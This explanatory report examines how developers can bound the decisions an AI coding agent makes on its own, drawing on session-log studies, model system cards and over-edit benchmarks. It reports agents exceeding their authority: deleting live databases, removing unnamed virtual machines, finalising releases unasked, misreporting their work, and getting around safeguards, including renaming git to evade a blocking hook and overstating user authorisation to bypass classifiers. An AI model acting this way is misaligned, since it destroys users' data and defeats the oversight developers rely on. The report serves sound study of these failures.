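# Bounding which gaps an AI coding agent may fill on its own

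## What is a gap in a coding request, and what does it mean to permit an agent to fill it?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming request. Developers usually write these requests in a sentence or two of ordinary language, which never settles everything the finished code has to settle. The agent makes the choices that the developer has left open. This report is about how a developer can specify which of those choices the agent may make.

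A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (some papers say "scaffold" or "framework"), gives it tools, runs its commands and asks the developer for approvals. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. In Anthropic's product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work in a loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to an outside service, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The approval mode determines how much of this the developer sees beforehand. In the strictest mode, the developer confirms every action. In looser modes, the harness lets low-risk edits through,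 and in the loosest, the agent runs without confirmation, sometimes inside a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the machine.

The agent's output is a patch, the full set of changes it has made to the codebase for one task. Developers check a patch by reading it and by running tests, small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do. Researchers often rely on tests alone. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for instance, gives agents real problem reports from public Python projects and counts a patch as a solution if the tests pass.

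### One request and its gaps

Take a web shop with a staff page that lists every order customers have ever placed. The page has grown slow, and a developer tells the agent: "add pagination to the order list". Pagination means cutting a long list into portions and showing one portion at a time. Any competent programmer could start on this request right away, and yet it leaves a good deal open:

- Numbered pages or infinite scroll? Numbered pages have links at the foot, while infinite scroll loads more orders as the reader moves down. With numbered pages a member of staff can tell a colleague to look at page 7, which infinite scroll makes impossible.
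- What is the default page size? Twenty orders would work, and so would fifty.
- In what order do the orders come? A list that appears whole can get by with a loose order. Once the software cuts it up, two orders with the same date may swap places between one page load and the next, so that a reader sees one of them twice and the other never. Someone has to choose a sort order, including a way to break ties.
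- What happens past the last page? If there are twelve pages and somebody asks for the thirteenth, the server could return an empty list, an error, or page 12 again.

Each of these is a gap, which is a decision that the work requires but the request leaves open. A fill is whatever the agent puts in the gap, whether code, a value or a choice of behaviour.

Some researchers use a narrower notion than this. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a request underspecified when it lacks information without which an expert could not produce a successful solution. But an expert could build a decent paginated list without asking any questions, and the developer might still dislike it. Ji and colleagues come closer. They call an instruction underspecified if it lacks the context an agent would need to act with confidence and so leaves the right operation, object or scope unstated.

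An agent can fill some gaps by looking at the existing code. If the shop's customer list already has numbered pages of twenty-five, most developers would expect the order list to match. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) examines this situation, using choices between alternatives that work equally well (how to write field names, how to report errors) where nearby code favors one of them. Such code is evidence of what the developer wants, though not always good evidence, since the customer list may be the page everyone complains about.

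Something the request doesn't mention is a gap only if adding pagination requires a decision about it. The request also doesn't mention the login code, the database schema (which defines the tables and columns that hold the orders), or the other endpoints (the addresses at which the server answers requests about, say, customers or invoices). These are not gaps, because pagination can be added while leaving them as they are.

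It can be unclear whether an action fills a gap or goes beyond the request. For example, sorting several million orders by date may be slow unless the database has an index on the date column, but adding an index changes the schema. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) offers a useful check for doubtful actions, which is to ask whether the task strictly required them. The index arguably fails this check, since the pages would be correct without it, though slower to load. An agent could mention the index without changing the schema.

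### Decisions, edits and actions

Permitting an agent to fill a gap means letting it make a choice without asking the developer first. The developer may still dislike the choice and change it later. The permission covers only the decision, not where in the code the agent may write the result or what it may do to the machine in the process. A boundary therefore has to specify which matters the agent may decide, which parts of the code it may edit, and which actions it may take.

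An agent can have permission to make a decision without having permission to make the edit that implements it, and vice versa. Suppose the developer has left the page size to the agent, and the agent picks fifty and sets it by changing a default that every list in the shop reads. The agent was allowed to choose the page size but not to change that default. Or suppose the agent stays inside the order list's own file, where it may edit freely, but drops cancelled orders from the list because the pages look tidier. Hiding those orders was not its decision to make, even though it could edit the file. Actions are a separate concern because they can leave no trace in the patch. For example, to test page 13, the agent needs enough orders to reach it, and it might insert ten thousand invented ones into a database that colleagues share.

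Others draw similar distinctions. The survey in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes many activities as having "a deciding part and a carrying-out part". Ji and colleagues borrow from a US government standard for access control and separate the operation, the object it applies to, and the environment in which it takes effect (a private test system or one that real customers use). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that settles which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must pause for clarification or approval. Any boundary needs a rule like this last one, because an agent that reaches the boundary has to do something.

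The scope of a request is the set of fills, edits and actions that it permits, openly or by implication. Most of this permission is implied. Lim and Neo use the term "effective mandate" for the range of action that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. They work it out from the literal request, any explicit limits ("only touch parser.py"), any loosening phrases ("clean it up while you're in there") and approvals from earlier in the session. Besides necessity, they test whether a reasonable user who read all the changes and their effects would be surprised or annoyed, and whether the action crossed a limit the user had stated or only an unspoken expectation. They treat crossing a stated limit as worst.

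These tests allow quite a lot of unrequested work. The agent may read any file, run the tests, choose variable names, and fix code that calls the order list in the old way and would otherwise break. It may also propose an improvement, provided it does not build it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives similar guidance. Claude should read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. It should also respect standards the user would never think to mention, such as staying in the programming language the project already uses.

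The surprise test is more subjective than the others, because two reasonable developers can disagree about whether a tidied comment is helpful or annoying.

### Failures of permission, and plain inability

Suppose a developer lets the agent choose the style of navigation, and the agent builds infinite scroll when the developer wanted numbered pages. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this misreading from real use. The agent has filled a permitted gap in a way the developer did not want. The developer had not stated the preference, and may not have been aware of it until the infinite scroll appeared on the screen.

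Filling a gap is different when the decision belongs to the developer. Suppose the accounting department runs a monthly export that fetches every order from the endpoint the order list uses. After the agent's change, that call could still return every order, or only the first fifty. The agent has to choose, so this is a gap. But the choice affects people who never open the order list, and a reasonable developer would expect to hear about it first. An agent that chooses alone has taken the developer's decision, even if it picks what the developer would have picked. Lim and Neo apply this principle in their scoring, giving an unauthorised action that turns out well the same mark as one that turns out badly if the breach of authority and the kind of impact are the same.

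An agent may also make changes that fill no gap. For example, it might rename a database column while working on nearby code, or modernise the login code. The task didn't require a decision about either, but someone now has to review the changes.

Overreach means an edit or action outside the scope, even a harmless or helpful one; several studies call it "overeager" behaviour. The rewritten login code and the silent decision about the accounting export are overreach, but the unwanted infinite scroll is not. Not all researchers draw the line there. Tang and colleagues put a plausible but wrong reading of a request in a separate category from "self-initiated overreach". Lim and Neo count an agent as overeager when it chooses between materially different readings of a vague request without telling the user, so they could count the infinite scroll as overeager if the agent didn't mention its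 choice. The two groups' rates of overreach are therefore not directly comparable.

All of this is different from being unable to do the job. An agent that gets its arithmetic wrong may repeat the last order of page 1 at the top of page 2. It attempted the right task but wrote faulty code. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes capability from authorisation. An agent can complete the stated task and still do damage through sensible-looking steps that the user never authorised. In the paper's example, an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes an old settings file that held the only copy of some live passwords.

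The distinction affects what tests can catch. A test that requests page 2 from the server and compares the orders will catch the repeated one. The same test passes if the agent used infinite scroll, because a scrolling page can fetch the same portions from the server, and it passes if the agent rewrote the login code, because it doesn't run that code. Better models should make fewer arithmetic slips, but it is much less obvious that they will identify which decisions a particular developer wanted to make personally.

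### Why a blanket rule fails

The most cautious boundary would require the agent to ask before filling any gap, but requests leave gaps at every level of detail, such as whether the first page is number 0 or 1, what the "next" button says, and which file gets the helper function. A developer who answered all such questions would have done most of the design work, and would need the files open to understand some of them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* acknowledges that explicit confirmation of every step would often be impractical, and warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. Ji and colleagues call this approval fatigue. The harm goes beyond lost time, because if the question about the accounting export arrives among thirty trivial ones, it is likely to get the same reflexive yes.

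Over-asking is also easy to miss in a measurement. Lim and Neo deliberately exclude excessive requests for clarification from their score. This is reasonable given what they want to measure, but an agent could ask about every variable name and still get the top score.

Letting the agent decide everything saves the developer from answering questions, but the developer must then check those decisions when reviewing the patch, which is harder because the patch doesn't identify them. The developer sees a line that sets the page size to fifty, and nothing on that line shows that the accounting export now stops at fifty orders. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) starts from the complaint that developers hand design decisions to agents, often without realising it. Review also comes too late for some actions, since the ten thousand invented orders are already in the shared database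 by the time anyone reads the patch.

So nearly everyone wants something in between, but it is hard to specify what. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* offers respondents a scale that runs from delegating nothing to delegating open-ended work with broad autonomy. Between these are small tasks, where the developer keeps every decision, and moderate tasks, where "the agent decides minor details". Whether a detail is minor depends on the context. Page size, for example, is a minor detail on a staff page but a major one if other companies have written programs that depend on it.

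The firms that train the models give general guidance on this. Anthropic wants Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects agents to fill in details on their own while controlling real-world side effects. The 2025 text did not let an agent step outside the scope, even when doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest. OpenAI replaced that text in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more stress on good judgment where instructions do not reach, combined with faithfulness to human intent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. An agent cannot determine from such general guidance whether this developer minds about the export.

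A developer can't set the agent's limits with a simple list of forbidden or permitted changes. A list of forbidden changes could go on indefinitely, and *Overeager Coding Agents* points out that users rarely say what is off-limits, which leaves the agent to infer it. The only complete list of permitted edits is the finished patch. To list a certain line of the page template, for example, someone must already have found out that the template calls the order list in the old way. Gaps also appear as the work goes on and depend on one another, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues observe of real tasks. If the agent chooses infinite scroll, the question of what to show past the last page largely disappears, but the agent must now decide how to keep the reader's position when a new order arrives at the top.

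The developer therefore has to write a rule that covers edits nobody has thought of yet, such as "change what the order page needs and nothing that another page reads". Program sketches do this with full precision. A sketch is a partial program with marked holes, and a tool may fill the holes but change nothing else. However, somebody has to write the partial program first.

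## How often do coding agents go beyond what developers asked?

Writing that partial program takes work, as does setting any other careful boundary. How much of it is worth doing depends on how often agents overstep without a boundary. The best evidence comes from logs of real programming sessions, which record what the developer asked for, what the agent did and what the developer typed next.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from more than 700 public repositories, which hold a project's code and its history. The developers had installed a tool that logs their agents' work and had agreed to publish the logs. A turn is one message from the developer and everything the agent does in reply. In sessions with Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. Claude Code paused to ask a clarifying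 question in about 3% of turns.

Baumann and colleagues found pushback in nearly half of all turns, but they define pushback broadly enough to include more than overreach. They count reports that something is broken, rejections of the agent's work, and corrections, which include messages that only supply missing information. If the agent shows twenty orders to a page and the developer replies "make it fifty", that may well count as pushback, though the agent only filled a gap that the developer had left to it.

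Some interruptions look like responses to overreach. One user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Developers also tend to step in when the agent is about to carry out its finished plan. The switch from planning to doing makes up 0.1% of all agent tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. At that point the developer can see some of the agent's choices and can still change them easily.

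### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues sorted the complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories by kind, which makes it possible to see how much of the friction concerns scope. Of these sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and the other 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat, so the two studies share some of their data.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did the sorting. It read each session as a whole because a complaint may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. Wherever a developer's messages revealed a breakdown, the model recorded an episode with supporting quotations, which produced 29,896 candidates. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked whether the quotations supported each claim and threw out nearly half the candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes. The most common fault was claiming that the agent had failed to do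 something it might have done outside the logged chat. Two human experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. They also rated how completely the method had caught the episodes in each of 30 sessions, and the average score was 1.77 out of 2.

GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by what had gone wrong. The table gives the shares for all sessions, and for editor and command-line sessions separately. In an editor, the developer has the code open beside the agent. On the command line, the developer types requests into a text window and usually delegates larger pieces of work.

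| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent violated a stated constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Agent misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Agent overreached on its own initiative | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
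| Agent ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label. On a sample of 100 episodes, the model's labels for what went wrong matched the experts' labels 84% of the time.

These are shares of episodes, not of sessions. The 10.20% share for overreach is about 1,640 episodes, so at most about 8% of sessions contained overreach that a developer visibly objected to. Sessions with an episode of any kind are far more common. Within the same repository, the next session had an episode 33.6% of the time after a session without one and 51.9% of the time after a session with one.

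The category "self-initiated overreach" is also narrower than overreach in the wider sense of any edit or action outside the scope. If an agent changes a file the developer had put off-limits, Tang and colleagues classify this as a violated constraint. They do the same with an agent that turned a minimal database change, letting one column stay empty, into a full migration workflow. But violated constraints also include lapses that have little to do with scope, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to. Overreach in the wider sense could therefore account for anything from a tenth to just under half of the episodes, and the published categories don't allow a closer estimate.

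Gaps appear most directly when agents misread intent. In 44.10% of these episodes, the cause was an underspecified request that the agent completed in a plausible way the developer did not want. In one, a developer working on a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate by hand.

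Episodes like this make up about 12% of the total, slightly more than self-initiated overreach. The comparison is rough because the model's labels for causes agreed with the experts' only 72% of the time. Still, it suggests that keeping agents strictly within scope would leave a problem of similar size unsolved. The meme page's developer needed the agent to fill the gap better or ask first.

### Questions taken as orders, and small jobs made large

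Tang and colleagues found two recurring patterns of overreach. In one, the developer asks a question and the agent edits the code. For example, a developer preparing a presentation asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape. The agent assumed landscape was the mistake and set the document to a 4:3 format, which it described as portrait. The developer, who wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape, still had no answer and now had to undo the change. Lim and Neo found this pattern about twice as often in Moonshot's Kimi K3 as in the next-highest of the three models they tested.

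An agent should sometimes edit in response to a question, since people often phrase requests as questions out of politeness or because they aren't sure the thing is possible. The developer who asked "could we paginate?" objected only to what the agent built, not to its building something. A rule that treated all questions alike would get either this case or the "why" case wrong, because a "why" question asks for an explanation, whereas "could we" usually proposes a change.

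In the other pattern, the agent takes a narrow task as permission to do a broader one. It adds infrastructure nobody requested or rearranges the program's architecture. In the web shop, the agent might write a general pagination library and move every list over to it, including the customer list and the invoices. Each step is related to pagination, so it is harder for a reviewer to tell where the task ended.

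Tang and colleagues also marked 39.29% of the overreach episodes as misread intent, including the slide. In these, the agent went too far partly because it misunderstood the request, and a clearer request might have prevented both faults. The other three-fifths show no sign of misreading. There, the developer would have needed to limit what the agent could do even once it understood the task.

Developers seem unusually likely to clean up overreach themselves. They took over in 13.33% of overreach episodes with a visible resolution, compared with 5.52% for episodes of all kinds. Tang and colleagues suspect that pressing "undo" is easier than describing what the agent should restore.

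### What the mistakes cost

Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time and some trust. In another 8.44%, the agent damaged something the developer could easily restore, typically the code it was working on. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse.

The harm was low in large part because developers caught the mistakes. Only 1,504 episodes have a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pointed it out, and in 2.99%, about 45 episodes, it corrected itself unprompted. Without a developer watching, some of the minor mistakes might have become serious. There is some sign of this in command-line sessions, where 7.82% of the episodes that did damage affected something outside the project, such as a live website, compared with 1.60% in editors.

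Several of the 11 severe cases involved an agent crossing a limit on its authority. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. A third, assigned to let users log in without a password, changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer reported that the existing user data was gone. The agent then prepared further changes that would have deleted the store again. Tang and colleagues list this last case as a violated constraint, but they write that the agent "should have" inferred the rule, so the developer had presumably never stated it.

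Such losses occasionally make the news. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, though he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. In 2026, an agent working in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, and the agent later wrote that it had broken the rules it was given.

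News reports can't show how common such losses are, because nobody reports the sessions without one. The session data include 11 severe episodes in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900. If that rate held elsewhere, a company running 200 sessions a day would have one roughly every ten days.

The figure is uncertain, however, because severity was the label on which GPT-5.4 did worst, matching the experts only 64% of the time. When Tang and colleagues repeated the procedure on 500 sessions with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. That supports the general picture that such damage is rare, but 2% of 16,118 would be over 300 cases rather than 11. Some of the worst sessions may also be missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues point out that their logs become public only if the developer saves some of the resulting work to the project. A developer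 who gives up and saves nothing leaves no record. Both collections also consist of public projects, and a company with a large customer database is unlikely to publish its sessions.

### What nobody complained about

These counts include an unwanted change only if the developer notices it, minds it and types something about it in the session. They would miss the agent's change that made the accounting export stop at fifty orders. The developer looks at the order page, sees the numbered pages and thanks the agent. An accountant discovers the missing orders at the end of the month and reports them by email, which the session logs don't include.

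Tang and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately, because guessing at a developer's unexpressed wishes would have produced many false episodes. They believe that their logs capture overreach more completely than small coding errors, which people often fix without comment. That is plausible for overreach that the developer notices. But their procedure was strict about work that the agent took on by itself. The instructions to GPT-5.4 told it not to record failures in such work, and gave "self-initiated refactoring" as an example. (Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does.)

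The model recorded many such cases anyway, and the second pass removed them. Of the 13,778 candidates the second pass rejected, 14.97% (about 2,060) were unrequested actions to which the developer had made no visible objection. That is more than the roughly 1,640 overreach episodes it kept.

The two numbers shouldn't be added together. Some of these developers were probably pleased with the extra work, and a reasonable reading of the request may have allowed it. Others may not have noticed the change, or may have undone it without saying so. Still, unrequested action is much more common in the records than complaints about it.

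SWE-chat contains some evidence that developers quietly undo agents' work. Baumann and colleagues compared the lines that agents wrote with the lines that developers committed, meaning saved to the project's history. Developers had deleted about 30% of the agents' lines. In 92 of 100 deletions that the researchers examined closely, the code did not come back in any form. The deletions don't show why developers rejected the code, which might have been faulty, badly written or outside the task. But developers could reject much of this code without telling the agent, and a study of complaints would miss those cases.

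### What the companies see in their own models

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, by roughly one episode per ten messages over a year on the line that Tang and colleagues fitted to the data. Self-initiated overreach also fell as a share of episodes, so developers complained about it less often per message. The shares of violated constraints and misreported work rose, but these problems did not necessarily become more common, because the overall rate fell. Part of the overall decline may come from a shift towards the command line, where there are 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editors.

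The data end in April 2026, and several models released since then have worried their makers. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which describes how it tested the models, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

To compare Sol with GPT-5.5, OpenAI took coding sessions from its own staff, cut them off partway and had each model continue from the same point. Another model simulated the results of commands so that nothing real could break. An automated monitor checked the model's reasoning and actions in each continuation and rated their severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Sol reached this level more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Unlike counting complaints,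 this method doesn't depend on users noticing the behaviour.

In one case from OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use, a dangerous gap appeared in the middle of a task. A user had authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware, but Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked. The request did not cover this situation, and Sol filled the gap by choosing three other machines, stopping the programs running on them and removing working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

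OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task, combined with a permissive reading of instructions that treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It adds that instructions stressing persistence can worsen the behaviour. If this diagnosis is right, a list of prohibitions is a particularly risky safeguard, because the model would treat anything missing from the list as permitted. The user with the virtual machines had named exactly what could be removed, and the model still went beyond those instructions.

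Two months later, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated processes broader permissions than the task required.

In a separate test, the models ran into barriers such as "access denied" errors while doing office work. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were designed to tempt the models, so these percentages are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary programming. OpenAI similarly treats the simulation as evidence about use inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety outside it.

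Lim and Neo describe related problems reported by the other developers. Moonshot reports "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it meets a minor problem or when the user's intent is ambiguous. Moonshot suspects that training on long tasks causes this. Anthropic saw Claude Mythos 5 make rare attempts to get around restrictions to reach some version of the user's goal. In one, a hook (a small program that checks actions before they run) blocked commands containing "git", the standard tool for managing versions of code, so the model gave the tool another name and carried on.

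Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. But Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such overstatement is a problem for any boundary that depends on the agent's own account of its permissions.

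The companies' reports focus on serious actions, such as destroying data and borrowing credentials. An agent that modernised the shop's login code while adding pagination would probably not reach level 3 on OpenAI's scale, and the developer might not complain if the new code worked.

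## How much of an agent's patch was not needed?

Complaints and monitors for dangerous actions are unlikely to catch a harmless rewrite of the login code, so several groups of researchers have examined the patches themselves to see how much of each one the task required. They consider an edit unneeded if the task's tests still pass without it, though the developer may still have wanted it.

Unneeded edits are easiest to measure when the smallest possible repair is already known. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) broke each of 400 short, working Python functions in one or two places and asked models to fix them. The smallest repair is to undo the damage, which in half the cases means changing a single token, such as a number, a name or an operator. In one function, a boundary was off by one, which can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4's repair passed the same five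 tests as the one-line fix, but it deleted five lines and added 60 to check the inputs, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve.

Zhu and colleagues score a repair by its excess edit distance:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the broken function, G is the known repair and M is the model's repair. The distance d is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them. A model that replaces 21 tokens has an excess of 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. The average excess over 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195, so a typical successful repair changed about a fifth of the function unnecessarily.

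Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, ran a similar test on programs with one to four single-line bugs each. They told the nine models they tested to make minimal edits, and measured precision, roughly the share of a model's changed lines that the repairs required. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs with a precision of 39.7%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75.7% with a precision of 71.8%, the highest of the nine.

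Researchers often test agents on whole projects with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from public Python projects. Each report comes with tests hidden from the agent and the patch the project's developers wrote. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' patches. All 28 systems changed more lines on average than the developers, and the median system changed 121.78% more.

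A line count doesn't show what the extra lines do, though Luo and colleagues treat them as verbosity that needs trimming. If a developer would add pagination in 30 lines and an agent uses 70, the other 40 might be tests for the new pages or a rewrite of the login code.

### Taking a patch apart

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, developed a method that separates these cases. They call it Delta Residue Attribution, and it works as follows:

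1. Replay the agent's recorded edits, noting which step of the session wrote each line.
2. Split the final patch into blocks. A block is a run of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file is one block. Sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
3. Revert one block, leave the rest of the patch in place, and run the task's tests.
4. If a test now fails, count the block as needed. If all the tests still pass, count it as unneeded.
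5. Restore the block and repeat with the next one. The score is the number of needed blocks divided by the number of all blocks.

Suppose the agent's pagination patch has eight blocks of code. The first seven each do one part of the task: reading the page number from the request, fetching one portion of the orders, sorting them, counting the pages, drawing the links, handling a request past the last page, and updating an old call to the order list. The eighth modernises the login code. If reverting any one of the first seven makes a test fail, and reverting the eighth does not, the score is 7/8 = 0.875.

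The score depends on the tests as well as the patch. If nobody wrote a test for a request past the last page, the block that handles it also counts as unneeded, and the same patch scores 6/8 = 0.75. The method can also miss unneeded code. Suppose the agent adds an unneeded function and, in another file, a line that calls it. Reverting the function alone breaks the call, so the function counts as needed, even though removing both together would break nothing.

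### Agents compared with developers

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 patches that pass their tasks' tests. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, wrote the patches using 18 different models. 6,728 are for SWE-bench Verified and 932 are for DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. The researchers also graded the developers' own patches, because people, too, write code that tests don't require.

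On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to the ratio that Luo and colleagues found. But 60% of the lines that agents changed were in test files, and the ratio leaves out the developers' tests because the benchmark stores them separately from the developers' patches. Outside test files the ratio falls to 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developers did.

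The benchmark replaces the test files before grading, so reverting a test can't make the task fail. Goel and colleagues therefore left tests out of the main score and counted them as "extra edits", along with the unneeded blocks. Of these extra edits, 61% were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments or formatting.

Many of the added tests were useful. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks and checked which tests caught them. The agents' tests caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. They also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A developer who asked only for pagination might welcome these tests, though someone still has to read and maintain them.

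For code, the average score was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers. Four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left more. Models that solve about the same number of tasks can still differ widely. Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. Harness choice made little difference in smaller comparisons.

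On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. This average understates the problem in long patches. About half the developers' patches, and many of the agents', contain a single block, which automatically scores 1 because reverting it brings the original problem back. When the blocks from all the patches are pooled, about 26% of the agents' blocks and about 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

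Agents wrote 83% of these blocks while building the fix and another 11% while revising it. Only 154 of the 3,987 came from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem, so few were leftovers from debugging. Reviewers can't safely skip the unneeded code, because 89% of the 3,559 blocks that were checked further changed the program's behaviour, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on inputs that the tests don't try.

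### Why a stricter check reverses the comparison

The researchers also used those further checks to grade code blocks in a second way. For each block that was unneeded according to the tests, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. The researchers ran the scripts on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developers' version of the program. They counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch, even though no test covered it.

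Under this stricter check, developers come out ahead:

| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| a test fails without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| a test fails without it, or it changes behaviour as the developers' patch does | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| a test fails without it, or it changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The developers' score is the same in the last two rows because the stricter check compares behaviour with their own patch. Any block of theirs that changes behaviour therefore passes automatically. An agent's block passes only if the agent made the same choice as the developers.

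Suppose the request doesn't say what should happen past the last page, and no test covers it. The agent adds a block that shows the last page again, while the developers leave the empty list that the database returns anyway. The agent's block is unneeded under the stricter check. If the developers had written that block and the agent had left the empty list, the block would have been needed.

For 44.6% of the agents' blocks that went through the further checks, the developers' version behaved as if the block were absent. For 35.5%, it behaved like the agent's full patch. This is good evidence that agents add more behaviour than the developers chose to add, but weaker evidence that the additions are bad, because the developers' patch is only one acceptable way to fill the gaps in the request.

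### Longer tasks

Most SWE-bench Verified tasks call for a small repair. DeepSWE is closer to the pagination request because its tasks ask for new features, and its patches have about six times as many blocks. On DeepSWE, code makes up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. The average score for code was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. No model did significantly better than the developers, and two did significantly worse.

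On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between the share of tasks solved and the score). On SWE-bench Verified there was no such relation. Stronger models may build more of what a long request describes, including parts that the tests don't check. They may also add more code that the request doesn't call for. Goel and colleagues did not run the stricter check on DeepSWE, so their data can't separate these two explanations. Better models alone may therefore not solve the problem, at least on feature requests.

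### Why small repairs look worse

Differences in the tasks partly explain why these scores seem inconsistent with models needlessly rewriting a fifth of a short function. Zhu et al. and Chai et al. planted bugs that take only a tiny change to fix, so almost any other change a model makes is unnecessary. Problems from real projects usually require more code.

Goel and colleagues grade whole blocks, which can overstate how much of a patch was needed. If a model replaces a run of 60 lines and only one of them fixes the bug, reverting the run brings the bug back, so all 60 lines count as needed. Their method is good at finding separate additions, such as the modernised login code, but poor at finding repairs that are much larger than necessary. The methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Chai and colleagues do catch such repairs.

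Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 530 of the most inflated repairs, all of which had passed the tests. Of these, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63.2% solved the task from scratch when a local fix would have been enough, and 34.7% changed the function's return value or side effects.

Luo and colleagues' figures fall between the two. Tests and scratch files explain their most extreme cases. Four systems changed more than eleven times as many lines as the developers, and each had such files in more than three-quarters of its successful patches. The median system had them in only seven of its successful patches, so they can't explain why it changed 121.78% more lines than the developers. Some of that increase comes from how Luo and colleagues average the per-task ratios. An agent that changes ten lines where the developers changed one adds 900% to the sum, even though both patches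 are small. But the median system's patches also raised cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, by 43.99% more than the developers' patches did. Added checks and fallbacks would increase that count.

### Refactoring and rejected patches

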